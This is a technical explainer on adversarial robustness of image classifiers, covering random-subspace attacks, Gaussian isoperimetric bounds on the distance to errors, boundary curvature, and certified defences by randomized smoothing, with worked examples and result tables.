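*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies cases between drawing a perturbation at random and searching in every direction. It chooses a random m-dimensional subspace and looks for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. When m = 1, the search runs along a single random line through the image, and when m equals the input dimension n, it covers all directions and finds the nearest error.

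For a linear classifier, the shortest adversarial perturbation in the subspace is typically about √(n/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. Only the part of w in the subspace can affect the score, and for a random subspace that part has on average a fraction m/n of the squared length of w. The score therefore falls about √(n/m) times more slowly than it would along w. In a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, an attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length, which may still be too small to see.

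Along a random line, the distance to the boundary is about √n times the distance to the nearest error, or 55 times for CIFAR-10, but this factor varies a good deal from line to line. The factor agrees with the noise formula. A random direction meets a flat boundary at distance d√n/Z, where d is the distance to the nearest error and Z is approximately a standard normal number. (If Z is negative, the direction leads away from the boundary.) One direction in a hundred has Z above 2.33. When d = 0.233, these directions meet the boundary within 5.54, the typical length of noise at σ = 0.1. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) contains an earlier proof of the √n factor for linear classifiers.

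Fawzi and colleagues tested the √(n/m) rule on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The table gives the average measured length divided by the predicted length, so 1 means the two match.

| Network and pictures | m = n/4 | m = n/16 | m = n/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.04 |

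At m = n/100, the standard deviation across pictures ranged from 0.06 for VGG-F to 0.34 for LeNet on MNIST. These results support the rule for subspaces with at least 1% of the dimensions, or about 1,500 for ImageNet. They do not cover single random lines, for which Fawzi and colleagues show only an example picture. Both lengths in each ratio are estimates from a search algorithm, so the true minimum lengths may be shorter.

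Such an attack can also work in a subspace that isn't random. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only perturbations that combined copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions. One such combination, too faint to see, made the network label a picture "pineapple".

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, later measured how often PGD succeeds when restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. They tested networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet over a range of perturbation sizes. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(m/n), as the linear calculation predicts. When ε instead limited the change to each pixel value, the success rate depended on εm/n, which also matches a linear model, because the effects of changing the m available pixel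 values add up. Success rates dropped markedly only when PGD could use less than about 10% of the dimensions.

### How flat the boundary has to be

A network's boundary can be nearly flat even if its score is far from linear, because the boundary consists only of the points where two labels tie. Fawzi and colleagues extended their rule to curved boundaries. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. If R is the smallest radius of all these balls, the curvature is κ = 1/R. A flat boundary has κ = 0.

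Their theorem requires that

κd ≤ 0.2m/(ζn),

where d is the distance from the picture to that boundary and ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. This must hold for every wrong label whose boundary is reasonably close. The corners where the boundaries of several labels meet do not count against the condition, because it treats each pair of labels separately. For large m, the shortest perturbation in the subspace is then, with high probability, between about 0.875 and 1.45 times √(n/m)·d.

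The condition is mild for large subspaces and very strict for small ones. For a subspace with a tenth of the dimensions, R must be at least about 50 times d. For a random line through a CIFAR-10 picture, R must be more than 15,000 times d, and ζ raises this minimum much further. At d = 0.233, that is a radius of over 3,500, while the space of CIFAR-10 pictures is only 55 across from corner to corner. The theorem therefore guarantees the √n rule for random lines only if the boundary is almost perfectly flat, although the rule may still hold when it isn't.

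Fawzi and colleagues could not measure κ directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries near random test images. They found very little curvature except where the boundaries of different labels met. With a curvature estimated from one slice, the condition held even for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. But a slice shows curvature in only one plane, and the boundary may curve more elsewhere.

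Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, replaced this condition with a more local one. Out to about the length of the noise from the picture, the boundary must lie between two parallel planes, one slightly closer than the nearest error and one slightly farther away. The boundary can have kinks, as those of many networks do. Under this condition, Gaussian noise must again be about √n times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to cause errors at a fixed rate, up to a factor that depends on the rate.

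The √n factor assumes that the noise is not concentrated in the directions the classifier uses. It also depends on how we measure the size of a perturbation. If we measure it by the largest change to any pixel, and a linear classifier uses only one pixel, random noise needs to be hardly any larger than an adversarial perturbation to cause an error. On this measure, the noise needs to be much larger only if the classifier spreads its weights over many pixels.

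Franceschi and colleagues checked their estimates on VGG-19 by measuring how much random noise it took to change the label 1.5% of the time. They had fitted the one free constant to a linear classifier for MNIST digits, yet the estimates were close for every type of noise they tried on 200 ImageNet pictures. They also predicted how coarsely one can round a picture's pixel values before its label changes, since rounding errors behave much like random noise. The prediction was a good approximation in a test on 8,000 pictures, most of which kept their label with as few as three bits (eight brightness levels) per value.

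Noise can also shift a network's average score, which does not happen with a linear classifier. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, found such shifts when they made random changes to prompts, such as typing errors, that left the meaning intact. If noise lowers an image classifier's average score for the correct label, the noise error rate rises even though the nearest error is no closer. The linear formula then underestimates the distance to the nearest error.

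## What the inequality does not prove

The inequality shows that the median distance from noisy points to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The clean input x₀ is exactly this far from the nearest error if the boundary is flat, but the inequality does not prove that the bound holds for x₀ when the boundary is curved. It also does not prove that an input with a low error rate in noise is safe from adversarial examples.

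| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| If a classifier errs in noise, most noisy points lie close to an error | Proved for every classifier |
| If a classifier errs in noise, the clean input lies close to an error | Depends on the shape of the error set |
| If a classifier rarely errs in noise, the clean input has no close errors | False |

### A clean input far from every error

Suppose a classifier correctly labels every point within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 picture x₀, where n = 3,072, and mislabels every point beyond. With noise at σ = 0.1, noisy points typically lie 5.54 from x₀, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so about 1% of them are errors. The median noisy point is about 0.165 from the nearest error, within the inequality's upper bound of 0.233. But x₀ itself is 5.71 from the nearest error, more than 24 times the distance given by the flat-boundary formula.

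An error rate of 1% in noise proves only that some error lies within about 5.71 of the clean input. If every error were farther away, less than 1% of the noisy points would be errors. No better bound is possible without an assumption about the shape of the error set.

A tester could recognise this case by changing the noise scale. The error rate would jump from almost zero at σ = 0.09 to almost 100% at σ = 0.11, because nearly all noisy points at a given scale are at almost the same distance from x₀. With a flat boundary, the error rate would rise only from 0.5% to 1.7%.

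Another error set is much harder to tell from a flat one. It is a half-space of errors whose boundary is 0.233 from x₀, except that every error within 4.95 of x₀ has been corrected. Fewer than one noisy point in two million lies that close to x₀, so the error rate stays at 1%. The median distance from a noisy point to an error also stays at 0.233, because the short step from a noisy point to the boundary almost always ends well outside the corrected region. But the nearest error to x₀ is now 4.95 away.

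This example shows that the clean input x₀ need not be close to the error set, even when noisy points lie about as far from errors as the inequality allows. Sets that nearly attain the smallest possible Gaussian perimeter must be close to half-spaces in probability, so the error set in this case is nearly a half-space. But the region around x₀ has almost no probability, so the error set can leave it out and still be close to a half-space. In the example, the half-space with a hole differs from the full one in probability by less than one part in two million. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) applies the same idea about near-optimal sets to classifiers in one dimension. If a classifier's error rate under attack is close to the lowest rate any classifier could achieve without an attack, its decision regions must be close to half-lines.

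Smaller noise would reveal the hole, but it would not reveal a small enough one. At σ = 0.08, errors would practically disappear, whereas a flat boundary would still give an error rate of 0.18%. At σ = 0.05, even a flat boundary produces only one error in about 610,000 samples, and the noisy points are still 2.77 from x₀, so a tester with a few million samples could not detect a hole of radius 2.5. Finding any errors closer than that requires searching near x₀ directly, for example with PGD.

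### How much the boundary can bend

If the error set E is convex, the clean input x₀ must be close to an error. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The plane through E's closest point to x₀, perpendicular to the line from x₀ to that point, has all of E on its far side. E therefore lies in a half-space at the same distance from x₀. That half-space has probability at least μ, so d(x₀, E) is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), as in the flat case.

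If E is a union of K half-spaces, or of any K convex sets, their probabilities add up to at least μ. At least one of them must then have probability μ/K or more, which gives

d(x₀, E) ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ/K).

The next table gives this bound for μ = 1% and σ = 0.1.

| Number of convex pieces K | Nearest error to the clean input |
|---|---|
| 1 | within 0.23 |
| 1,000 | within 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | within 0.56 |
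| 10²¹ | within 1.0 |
| 10⁷⁰⁷ | within 5.7 |

The bound grows so slowly that a million separate error regions raise it by a factor of only 2.4. To keep every error 5.71 away, as in the example with the ball, the error set must have more than 10⁷⁰⁷ convex pieces.

This does not settle the question for real networks. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into convex regions and computes a linear function in each, so its errors form a finite number of convex pieces. But N units can produce up to 2^N regions, and 2^N exceeds 10⁷⁰⁷ once N reaches about 2,350. Modern image classifiers have far more units than that. In practice, the question is whether a modest number of pieces contains a large share of the errors. If 1,000 pieces contain half of the errors, there must be an error within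 0.44 of the clean input.

Curvature gives another way to measure the effect of shape. Suppose the boundary curves around x₀ like the inside of a bowl, with radius R in every direction. Noise moves a point sideways by about σ√n, where the boundary has bent towards it by about σ²n/(2R). For a large R, the distance to the nearest error is therefore

d(x₀, E) ≈ −σΦ⁻¹(μ) + σ²n/(2R).

At R = 1,000, the nearest error is 0.248 away instead of 0.233. At R = 100, it is 0.386 away, two thirds farther than the flat formula predicts, even though this radius is almost twice the diagonal of the space of CIFAR-10 pictures. If the error region bulges towards x₀ instead, the second term changes sign, and at R = 100 the nearest error is only 0.079 away.

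When the curvature differs between directions, n/R becomes the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A slight curve in thousands of directions can matter a great deal, even though one strongly curved direction hardly matters. A two-dimensional slice of the boundary is therefore poor evidence that the sum is small. With R = 100, the boundary in a slice reaching 5.54 to the side would bend by only about 0.15 and could easily look straight, but the sum of the curvatures could still be large enough to make the prediction inaccurate.

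Slices can also make a boundary look farther away than it is. Ford and colleagues show a slice through a clean image and two errors found with noise at σ = 0.05, and the boundary doesn't appear to come close to the image. A flat boundary would produce the same picture. The directions from the image to the two errors are almost perpendicular to the shortest route to the boundary, so the slice contains very little of that route's direction. At the 1.7% error rate in this case, a flat boundary 0.106 from the image would appear about 1.7 away in the slice.

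### Evidence against a flat boundary

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, question whether boundaries near adversarial examples are flat. They measure a picture's "0.7-persistence", the largest noise scale up to which at least 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. Near a flat boundary, this scale is about 1.9 times the picture's distance from the boundary on either side, so it should fall steadily to zero as the picture approaches the boundary and rise at the same rate beyond it.

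They followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version that the VGG-16 network labelled an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped suddenly at the boundary, and they concluded that the boundary curves in favour of the original label. Across many goldfinch pictures, the originals were on average about 13 times as persistent as their adversarial versions on VGG-16, and about three times as persistent on AlexNet, an older network. These averages are weaker evidence of curvature than the sudden drop, because an attack that stops just past a flat boundary would also produce pictures with low persistence.

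Bell and colleagues also measured the angles at which straight lines between pictures cross the boundary. Lines towards adversarial examples crossed it closer to a right angle than lines between ordinary test pictures did. Bell and colleagues concluded that high dimension is not the only cause of adversarial examples and that the slant of the boundary may contribute.

These findings weaken the case for treating the flat-boundary formula as exact, but they do not show that clean inputs are safer than it suggests. If noise around an adversarial example mostly restores the original label, the error region takes up less than half of the space around that point. The errors then bulge towards the clean input x₀, so the nearest error is closer than the formula predicts from the noise error rate. A serious objection to the claim about clean inputs would need evidence that the boundary curves the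 other way, around x₀. The direction and amount of curvature in trained networks have to be measured.

### Close errors that noise does not reveal

A classifier can have a low error rate in noise and still have errors close to x₀. Suppose it errs only inside a ball of radius 0.05 centred 0.1 from x₀, in 3,072 dimensions. The nearest error is then 0.05 away, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 moves x₀ into the ball with probability below 10⁻⁵⁶⁰⁰.

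Noise can rarely hit an error region even when the region is large and close to x₀. If the errors fill a ball of radius 10, almost twice the typical length of the noise, and the ball's surface comes within 0.05 of x₀, noise hits the ball with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰. With a flat boundary at the same distance, 31% of noisy points would be errors. The ball's surface curves away from x₀ in all 3,071 directions perpendicular to the line from x₀ to the ball's centre, so a noisy point that has moved 5.54 sideways is far from the ball.

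The isoperimetric inequality is consistent with both cases because it only sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. Noisy points can be robust only if the error rate in noise is very low, but an error rate that low does not guarantee that the clean input is robust.

Sutton and colleagues call a classifier "probabilistically stable" if random noise hardly ever changes the label it assigns, and note that it can still be unstable against a chosen perturbation. In their experiment on German traffic signs, the attack succeeded on 77% of the test pictures, but random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack's changed the label on only 0.36% of those pictures.

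Some researchers deliberately aim for robustness to most perturbations rather than all. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose this as a compromise between ordinary training and adversarial training. They consider adversarial training too conservative because it guards against the worst perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* compares the approach with control theory, where engineers often accept a small probability of failure. But for Gaussian noise, robustness to most perturbations implies little about the worst case, since even with a 1% error rate, at least half of the noisy copies are close to an error.

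These examples also show the limits of the noise test that Ford and colleagues recommend for defences. The errors it finds are real, but a low error rate does not rule out others close to the clean input. An unchanged rate also does not prove that a defence has failed. The defence may have moved errors away from clean inputs without making them rarer in noise, as happened with one adversarially trained MNIST network. Randomized smoothing turns results in noise into a guarantee for the clean input, but the guarantee applies to a majority vote of the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of the input, not to the original classifier.

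If a classifier makes no errors in noise, the inequality gives no bound. In *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, Dohmatob (2020) groups the argument of Ford and colleagues with theories that derive adversarial examples from ordinary errors. He contrasts these theories with bounds that hold for every classifier, including those that make no ordinary errors. Such bounds depend on how the classes are distributed.

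### When noise changes what a picture shows

Ford and colleagues assume that a noisy picture has the same correct label as the original. This assumption fails when the noise is strong enough. If the noise turns a handwritten 3 into what most people would read as an 8, a classifier that answers "8" has not made a mistake. The inequality still holds for the set E, but some of the points in E are not errors.

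The bound grows only slightly if only some of the label changes are errors. Suppose the classifier changes its label on 1% of the noisy copies, and in half of these cases the correct label has changed too. The errors still have a probability of 0.5%, which gives a median distance of at most 0.258 instead of 0.233. Even if nine tenths of the label changes were correct, the bound would be only 0.309. If all of them were correct, the inequality would show only that many noisy pictures lie close to pictures of something else, which is not a flaw in the classifier.

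Gaussian noise also pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Software usually resets these to 0 or 1, so the noise is no longer exactly Gaussian. The bound still holds, because resetting never increases the distance between two pictures. If μ is the error rate after resetting, at least half of the resulting pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error whose pixel values are also all between 0 and 1.

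### Limits on the change to each pixel

Many studies limit the ℓ∞ distance instead of the ℓ2 distance, often to 8/255 (0.031) on CIFAR-10. The inequality bounds the ℓ2 distance to the nearest error, which does not determine the ℓ∞ distance.

For a linear classifier, Franceschi and colleagues give the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary as |f(x₀)|/‖w‖₁, where f(x₀) is the score and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The next table applies this formula to three classifiers that all have a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1 and therefore the same ℓ2 distance to the boundary, 0.233.

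| Weights of the linear classifier | ℓ∞ distance | Steps on the 256-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in size for all pixel values | 0.0042 | 1.1 |
| Drawn from a normal distribution | 0.0053 | 1.3 |
| Zero for all but one pixel value | 0.233 | 59 |

An attack limited to 8/255 therefore succeeds easily against the first two classifiers and fails against the third. Testing with random noise cannot reveal this difference, because all three have the same error rate at every noise scale.

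*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) extends the isoperimetric inequality to a family of distances that includes ℓ∞, and to Gaussian noise that differs between pixels. For equal, independent noise on every pixel, the guaranteed share of noisy points within ε of an error is again Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). This guarantee cannot be improved for ℓ∞, because a classifier that uses a single pixel attains it. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, the guarantee for ε = 8/255 is 2.2% of noisy points. For a linear classifier with equal weights on all pixels, practically all noisy points are within that distance of an error. A strong conclusion about ℓ∞ attacks therefore needs an assumption about how widely the classifier distributes its weights across pixels.

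### What an attacker can find

The inequality proves that close errors exist but gives no method for finding them. As Fawzi and colleagues point out, looking for worst-case perturbations requires full knowledge of the classifier, which an attacker may not have. Gradients can be useless even with that knowledge. In the example with the small ball of errors, the classifier's scores could be constant outside the ball, so the gradient at x₀ would be zero. An attacker would then have to find the ball another way, and random sampling would almost never hit it.

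An attacker may not need an error close to the original input. If the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies and visible noise is acceptable, the attacker can submit noisy copies until one is misclassified, which will take 100 attempts on average. The attacker needs no gradients and no knowledge of the classifier beyond the labels it returns.

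## Randomized smoothing: the same formula as a guarantee

Randomized smoothing runs the classifier on many noisy copies of a picture and returns the majority label. If the classifier errs on only 1% of the noisy copies, the majority label is almost certain to be right. To change it, an attacker must perturb the picture enough that the classifier errs on about half of its noisy copies. The error rate in noise around the clean picture gives a proven minimum length for any such perturbation.

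In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the largest lower bound on the length of an adversarial perturbation that the vote shares alone can guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues had already used the method as a provable defence, and Li and colleagues had strengthened the guarantee, but both bounds were smaller than necessary.

### The theorem

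Cohen and colleagues call the original classifier the base classifier. At any input x, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give to x plus Gaussian noise at scale σ. Suppose there are two labels and the winning one has probability p, which is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same label at every point closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

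This distance is the certified radius. If the winning label is correct, the base classifier's error rate in noise is μ = 1 − p. The bell curve is symmetric, so Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) = −Φ⁻¹(μ), and the certified radius equals −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is also the isoperimetric bound on the median distance from a noisy point to an error. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, both are 0.233.

With more than two labels, let p_A be the probability of the winner and p_B that of the runner-up. The certified radius is then

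R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

If the winner gets 60% of the votes and no other label gets more than 10%, the radius is 0.77σ, three times what the two-label formula gives for p = 60%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies to existing networks without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. It guarantees that the vote is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about a picture, a certificate proves only that it stays wrong on nearby pictures.

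### Why a half-space is the worst case

Let E be the error set of the base classifier, and let μ be its probability under noise centred on x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ of length ε, which moves the centre of the noise to x + δ. In the two-label case, the vote can change only if the probability of E is then at least one half. The proof finds the highest probability that any such set could have after the shift.

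The first step compares the density of the noise at a point z before and after the move. The density after the move, divided by the density before it, is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ε²/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance.

Let H be the half-space beyond a plane perpendicular to δ, with the plane placed so that H has probability μ before the move, and let t be the ratio on that plane. Any other set E of probability μ includes some points outside H and leaves out some points inside it, and these two parts have the same probability before the move. The move multiplies the probability of the part outside H by at most t and that of the part inside H by at least t. Replacing the first part with the second turns E into H without lowering the probability after the move, so no set of probability μ ends up with a higher probability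 than H. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

The plane lies at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from x, and the move brings the centre of the noise closer to it by ε. The probability of H therefore rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), which stays below one half as long as ε is less than −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Since H is itself a possible error set, the vote share alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. For a linear base classifier with two labels, Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing changes no labels and that the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose σ = 1 and the errors fill a slab that extends 0.613 to either side of x. The correct label then wins with 54% of the votes, which certifies a radius of only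 0.1. But moving x never increases the probability of the slab, so the correct label wins everywhere.

Salman, Yang and colleagues gave a shorter proof based on slopes in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). Let s(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x gets a particular label. They proved a lemma that Φ⁻¹(s(x)) changes by at most ε/σ when x moves by ε. A label with probability p therefore keeps its majority for a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p), because Φ⁻¹(½) = 0. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves the lemma independently.

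To prove it, Salman and colleagues show that s can rise at a rate of at most I(s)/σ in any direction, and that a half-space attains this rate. The function I also gives the smallest possible Gaussian perimeter in the isoperimetric theorem. At σ = 1, I(μ) is therefore both the fastest rate at which a set of probability μ can gain probability when it shifts and the slowest rate at which it can gain probability when it expands in every direction.

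### Shifting a set and enlarging it

Moving the noise by δ has the same effect on probabilities as moving the error set by −δ. With σ = 1 and a shift of length ε in any direction, the two theorems combine into

P(E shifted by ε) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε) ≤ P(E_ε).

The shifted set always lies inside the enlargement E_ε, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The two theorems show that the value for a half-space lies between the two sides. All three are equal when the set is a half-space shifted straight towards the centre of the noise.

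The next table shows how far apart the two sides can be for other sets, with μ = 1%, σ = 0.1 and ε = 0.233 in 3,072 dimensions.

| Error set | Probability after the worst shift | Probability of the enlargement |
|---|---|---|
| One half-space | 50% | 50% |
| Two half-spaces facing each other, with 0.5% each | 40% | 80% |
| Everything more than 5.71 from the clean input | 1.2% | 83% |

In the last case, most noisy points have an error within a distance of 0.233, directly outwards from the clean input. But outwards is a different direction for each noisy point, so no single shift moves many of them into the error set. An attacker of the base classifier can choose a new perturbation for each noisy point, while an attacker of the smoothed classifier has to choose one before the noise is drawn, and it has to work for about half of the draws.

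The same number can limit robustness in one theorem and guarantee it in the other because the theorems concern the errors of different classifiers. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy points lie within 0.233 of an error of the base classifier, while the clean input lies at least 0.233 from every error of the smoothed classifier. A point that the base classifier gets wrong is an error of the smoothed classifier only if the base classifier also gets enough of that point's noisy copies wrong.

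We therefore cannot infer from the guarantee how far the clean input is from an error of the base classifier. If the base classifier errs only in a tiny ball close to the clean input, noise practically never lands in the ball, so the ball barely affects the vote and the smoothed classifier has no error there.

A larger certified radius requires either stronger noise or fewer errors. As with the isoperimetric bound, even a large cut in the error rate increases the radius only a little. Doubling σ doubles the radius if the error rate stays the same, but stronger noise hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy pictures because a network trained only on clean ones can't be relied on to label noisy ones correctly.

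### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They first classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as their guess for the most probable label. They then classify 100,000 new noisy copies and compute a lower bound on that label's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, they use it in place of p in the formula. Otherwise they issue no certificate.

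The table shows the result at σ = 0.1 when exactly 1% of the sampled copies are errors.

| Noisy copies | Errors | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 91.1% | 0.135 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 97.6% | 0.198 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 98.9% | 0.229 |
| No sampling error | 1% | 99% | 0.233 |

Sampling also limits the radius. If all N copies get the same label, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/N). For N = 100,000, this gives a radius of at most 3.81σ, even if the base classifier never errs. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

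Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture. A prediction without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies, took 0.15 seconds. The prediction procedure returns no answer when the vote is too close, and an attacker can exploit this. A perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius leaves the true majority correct, but it may bring the vote so close to a tie that the procedure often returns no answer.

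### Certified results on ImageNet

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3 on full-size ImageNet pictures, choosing the best noise scale for each radius. No other certified defence had worked on such pictures at the time. Later that year, Salman and colleagues raised the figures to 56% at radius 0.5 and 28% at radius 2 by training against attacks on the smoothed classifier.

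Much of the later progress came from cleaning the noisy copies before classifying them. In a method Carlini and colleagues published in 2023, a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) denoises each copy in one step, and an ordinary classifier then labels it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) compares this method with its own, in which a second smoothed classifier chooses the noise scale for each picture. The certificate remains valid if the chosen scale is the same throughout the certified ball, and the second classifier's own certificate proves that it is.

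| Method on ImageNet | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise scale chosen per picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The zero in the first row is due to the sampling limit. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Choosing the scale for each picture avoids this limit and beats an earlier adaptive method at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but the fixed scale of 0.5 still does better at every radius where it can give a guarantee. At radius 2, none of the methods they compare matches the 28% that Salman and colleagues reported in 2019, so the gains since then have been at small radii.

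Smoothing also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. The classifier in the diffusion method gets 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right when used alone, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), compared with 74.4% for the vote at σ = 0.5 and 56.0% at σ = 1.0.

The main alternative avoids sampling by limiting how steeply a network's scores can change. If moving the input a distance ε moves the vector of scores a distance of at most Lε, then the gap between the top two scores, divided by L√2, is a certified radius. Brau and colleagues explain that this method takes a single run of the network and gives a guarantee that is certain rather than probable. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of the same kind.

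All these radii are small compared with changes that people overlook. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, changes each value by a third of a brightness step. Ford and colleagues found that perturbations of length 5 can be hard to see. With σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, randomized smoothing could not certify a radius that large for any picture.

### Limits for small changes to every pixel

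Gaussian smoothing guarantees robustness within an ℓ2 radius. An attacker who may change each of an image's n values by up to ε can produce a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√n, so certifying an ℓ∞ limit of ε this way requires an ℓ2 radius that grows with the size of the image. The next table gives the noise scale needed for the usual limit of 8/255 when the winning label has 99% of the votes.

| Pictures | ℓ2 radius needed | Noise scale needed |
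|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| ImageNet | 12.2 | 5.2 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise at σ = 5.2 would hide almost everything in a picture. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only two thirds of a brightness step.

Other kinds of noise do not remove this obstacle. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) studied noise distributions that guarantee an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier. They proved that if the gap between the top two labels' scores stays fixed, the mean square of any such noise must grow at least in proportion to nε² for 99% of the pixels. The noise per pixel therefore grows like ε√n, as it does for Gaussian noise. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for noise that is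 independent and identically distributed across pixels, and found that Gaussian noise already scales with n essentially as well as possible.

The shape of the noise can still matter at a given dimension. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives the best shape for each type of perturbation when the vote is nearly tied. These shapes, called Wulff crystals, solve a minimisation problem among all sets of the same volume, as balls do in the classical isoperimetric problem. The theorem does not cover clear majorities, although the same noise worked well for them in experiments. No choice of shape can stop the required noise from growing with n, because the result of Blum and colleagues covers every noise distribution. Their result does not rule out methods that use more information about the base classifier than its vote shares.

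For ℓ2 perturbations, a higher dimension need not tighten the limit on the certified radius. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues that limits the certified ℓ2 radius for any symmetric noise to 5/√n times a typical length of the noise, where n is the dimension. Gaussian noise has a typical length of about σ√n, so for a fixed σ the bound stays near 5σ whatever the size of the picture. The bound shrinks with n only if the length of the noise grows more slowly than √n. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures tolerate a higher σ, because their content remains recognisable in noise that would hide it at low resolution.

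### Learning a robust classifier from Gaussian data

Smoothing makes a classifier more robust after training. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, studied whether an algorithm can instead learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust when the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They measure robustness by the boundary volume, the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of the boundary between two labels. As r shrinks to zero, the boundary volume divided by 2r approaches the Gaussian surface area of the boundary, the perimeter whose minimum the isoperimetric theorem gives.

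The theorem also limits how much of the data can lie far from the boundary. If each of the two labels covers half of the data, enlarging either region by r raises its probability to at least Φ(r), so the enlarged regions overlap with a probability of at least 2Φ(r) − 1. For r = 0.1, this means at least about 8% of the data lie within 0.1 of the boundary. A flat boundary through the centre attains this minimum.

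Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio studied a standard learning method that fits a polynomial to the data and uses its sign as the label. They showed that the method takes less time when the best classifier has a small surface area. But the polynomial it finds may not be robust, even if the best classifier is. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates flips whenever one of them changes sign, and half of all Gaussian points lie within 0.009 of a point where this happens.

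Lange and colleagues describe fragile classifiers as having many tiny "islands" where the label changes, close to data points but too small for random tests to find. Averaging the labels around each point removes an island because most of the surrounding points lie outside it.

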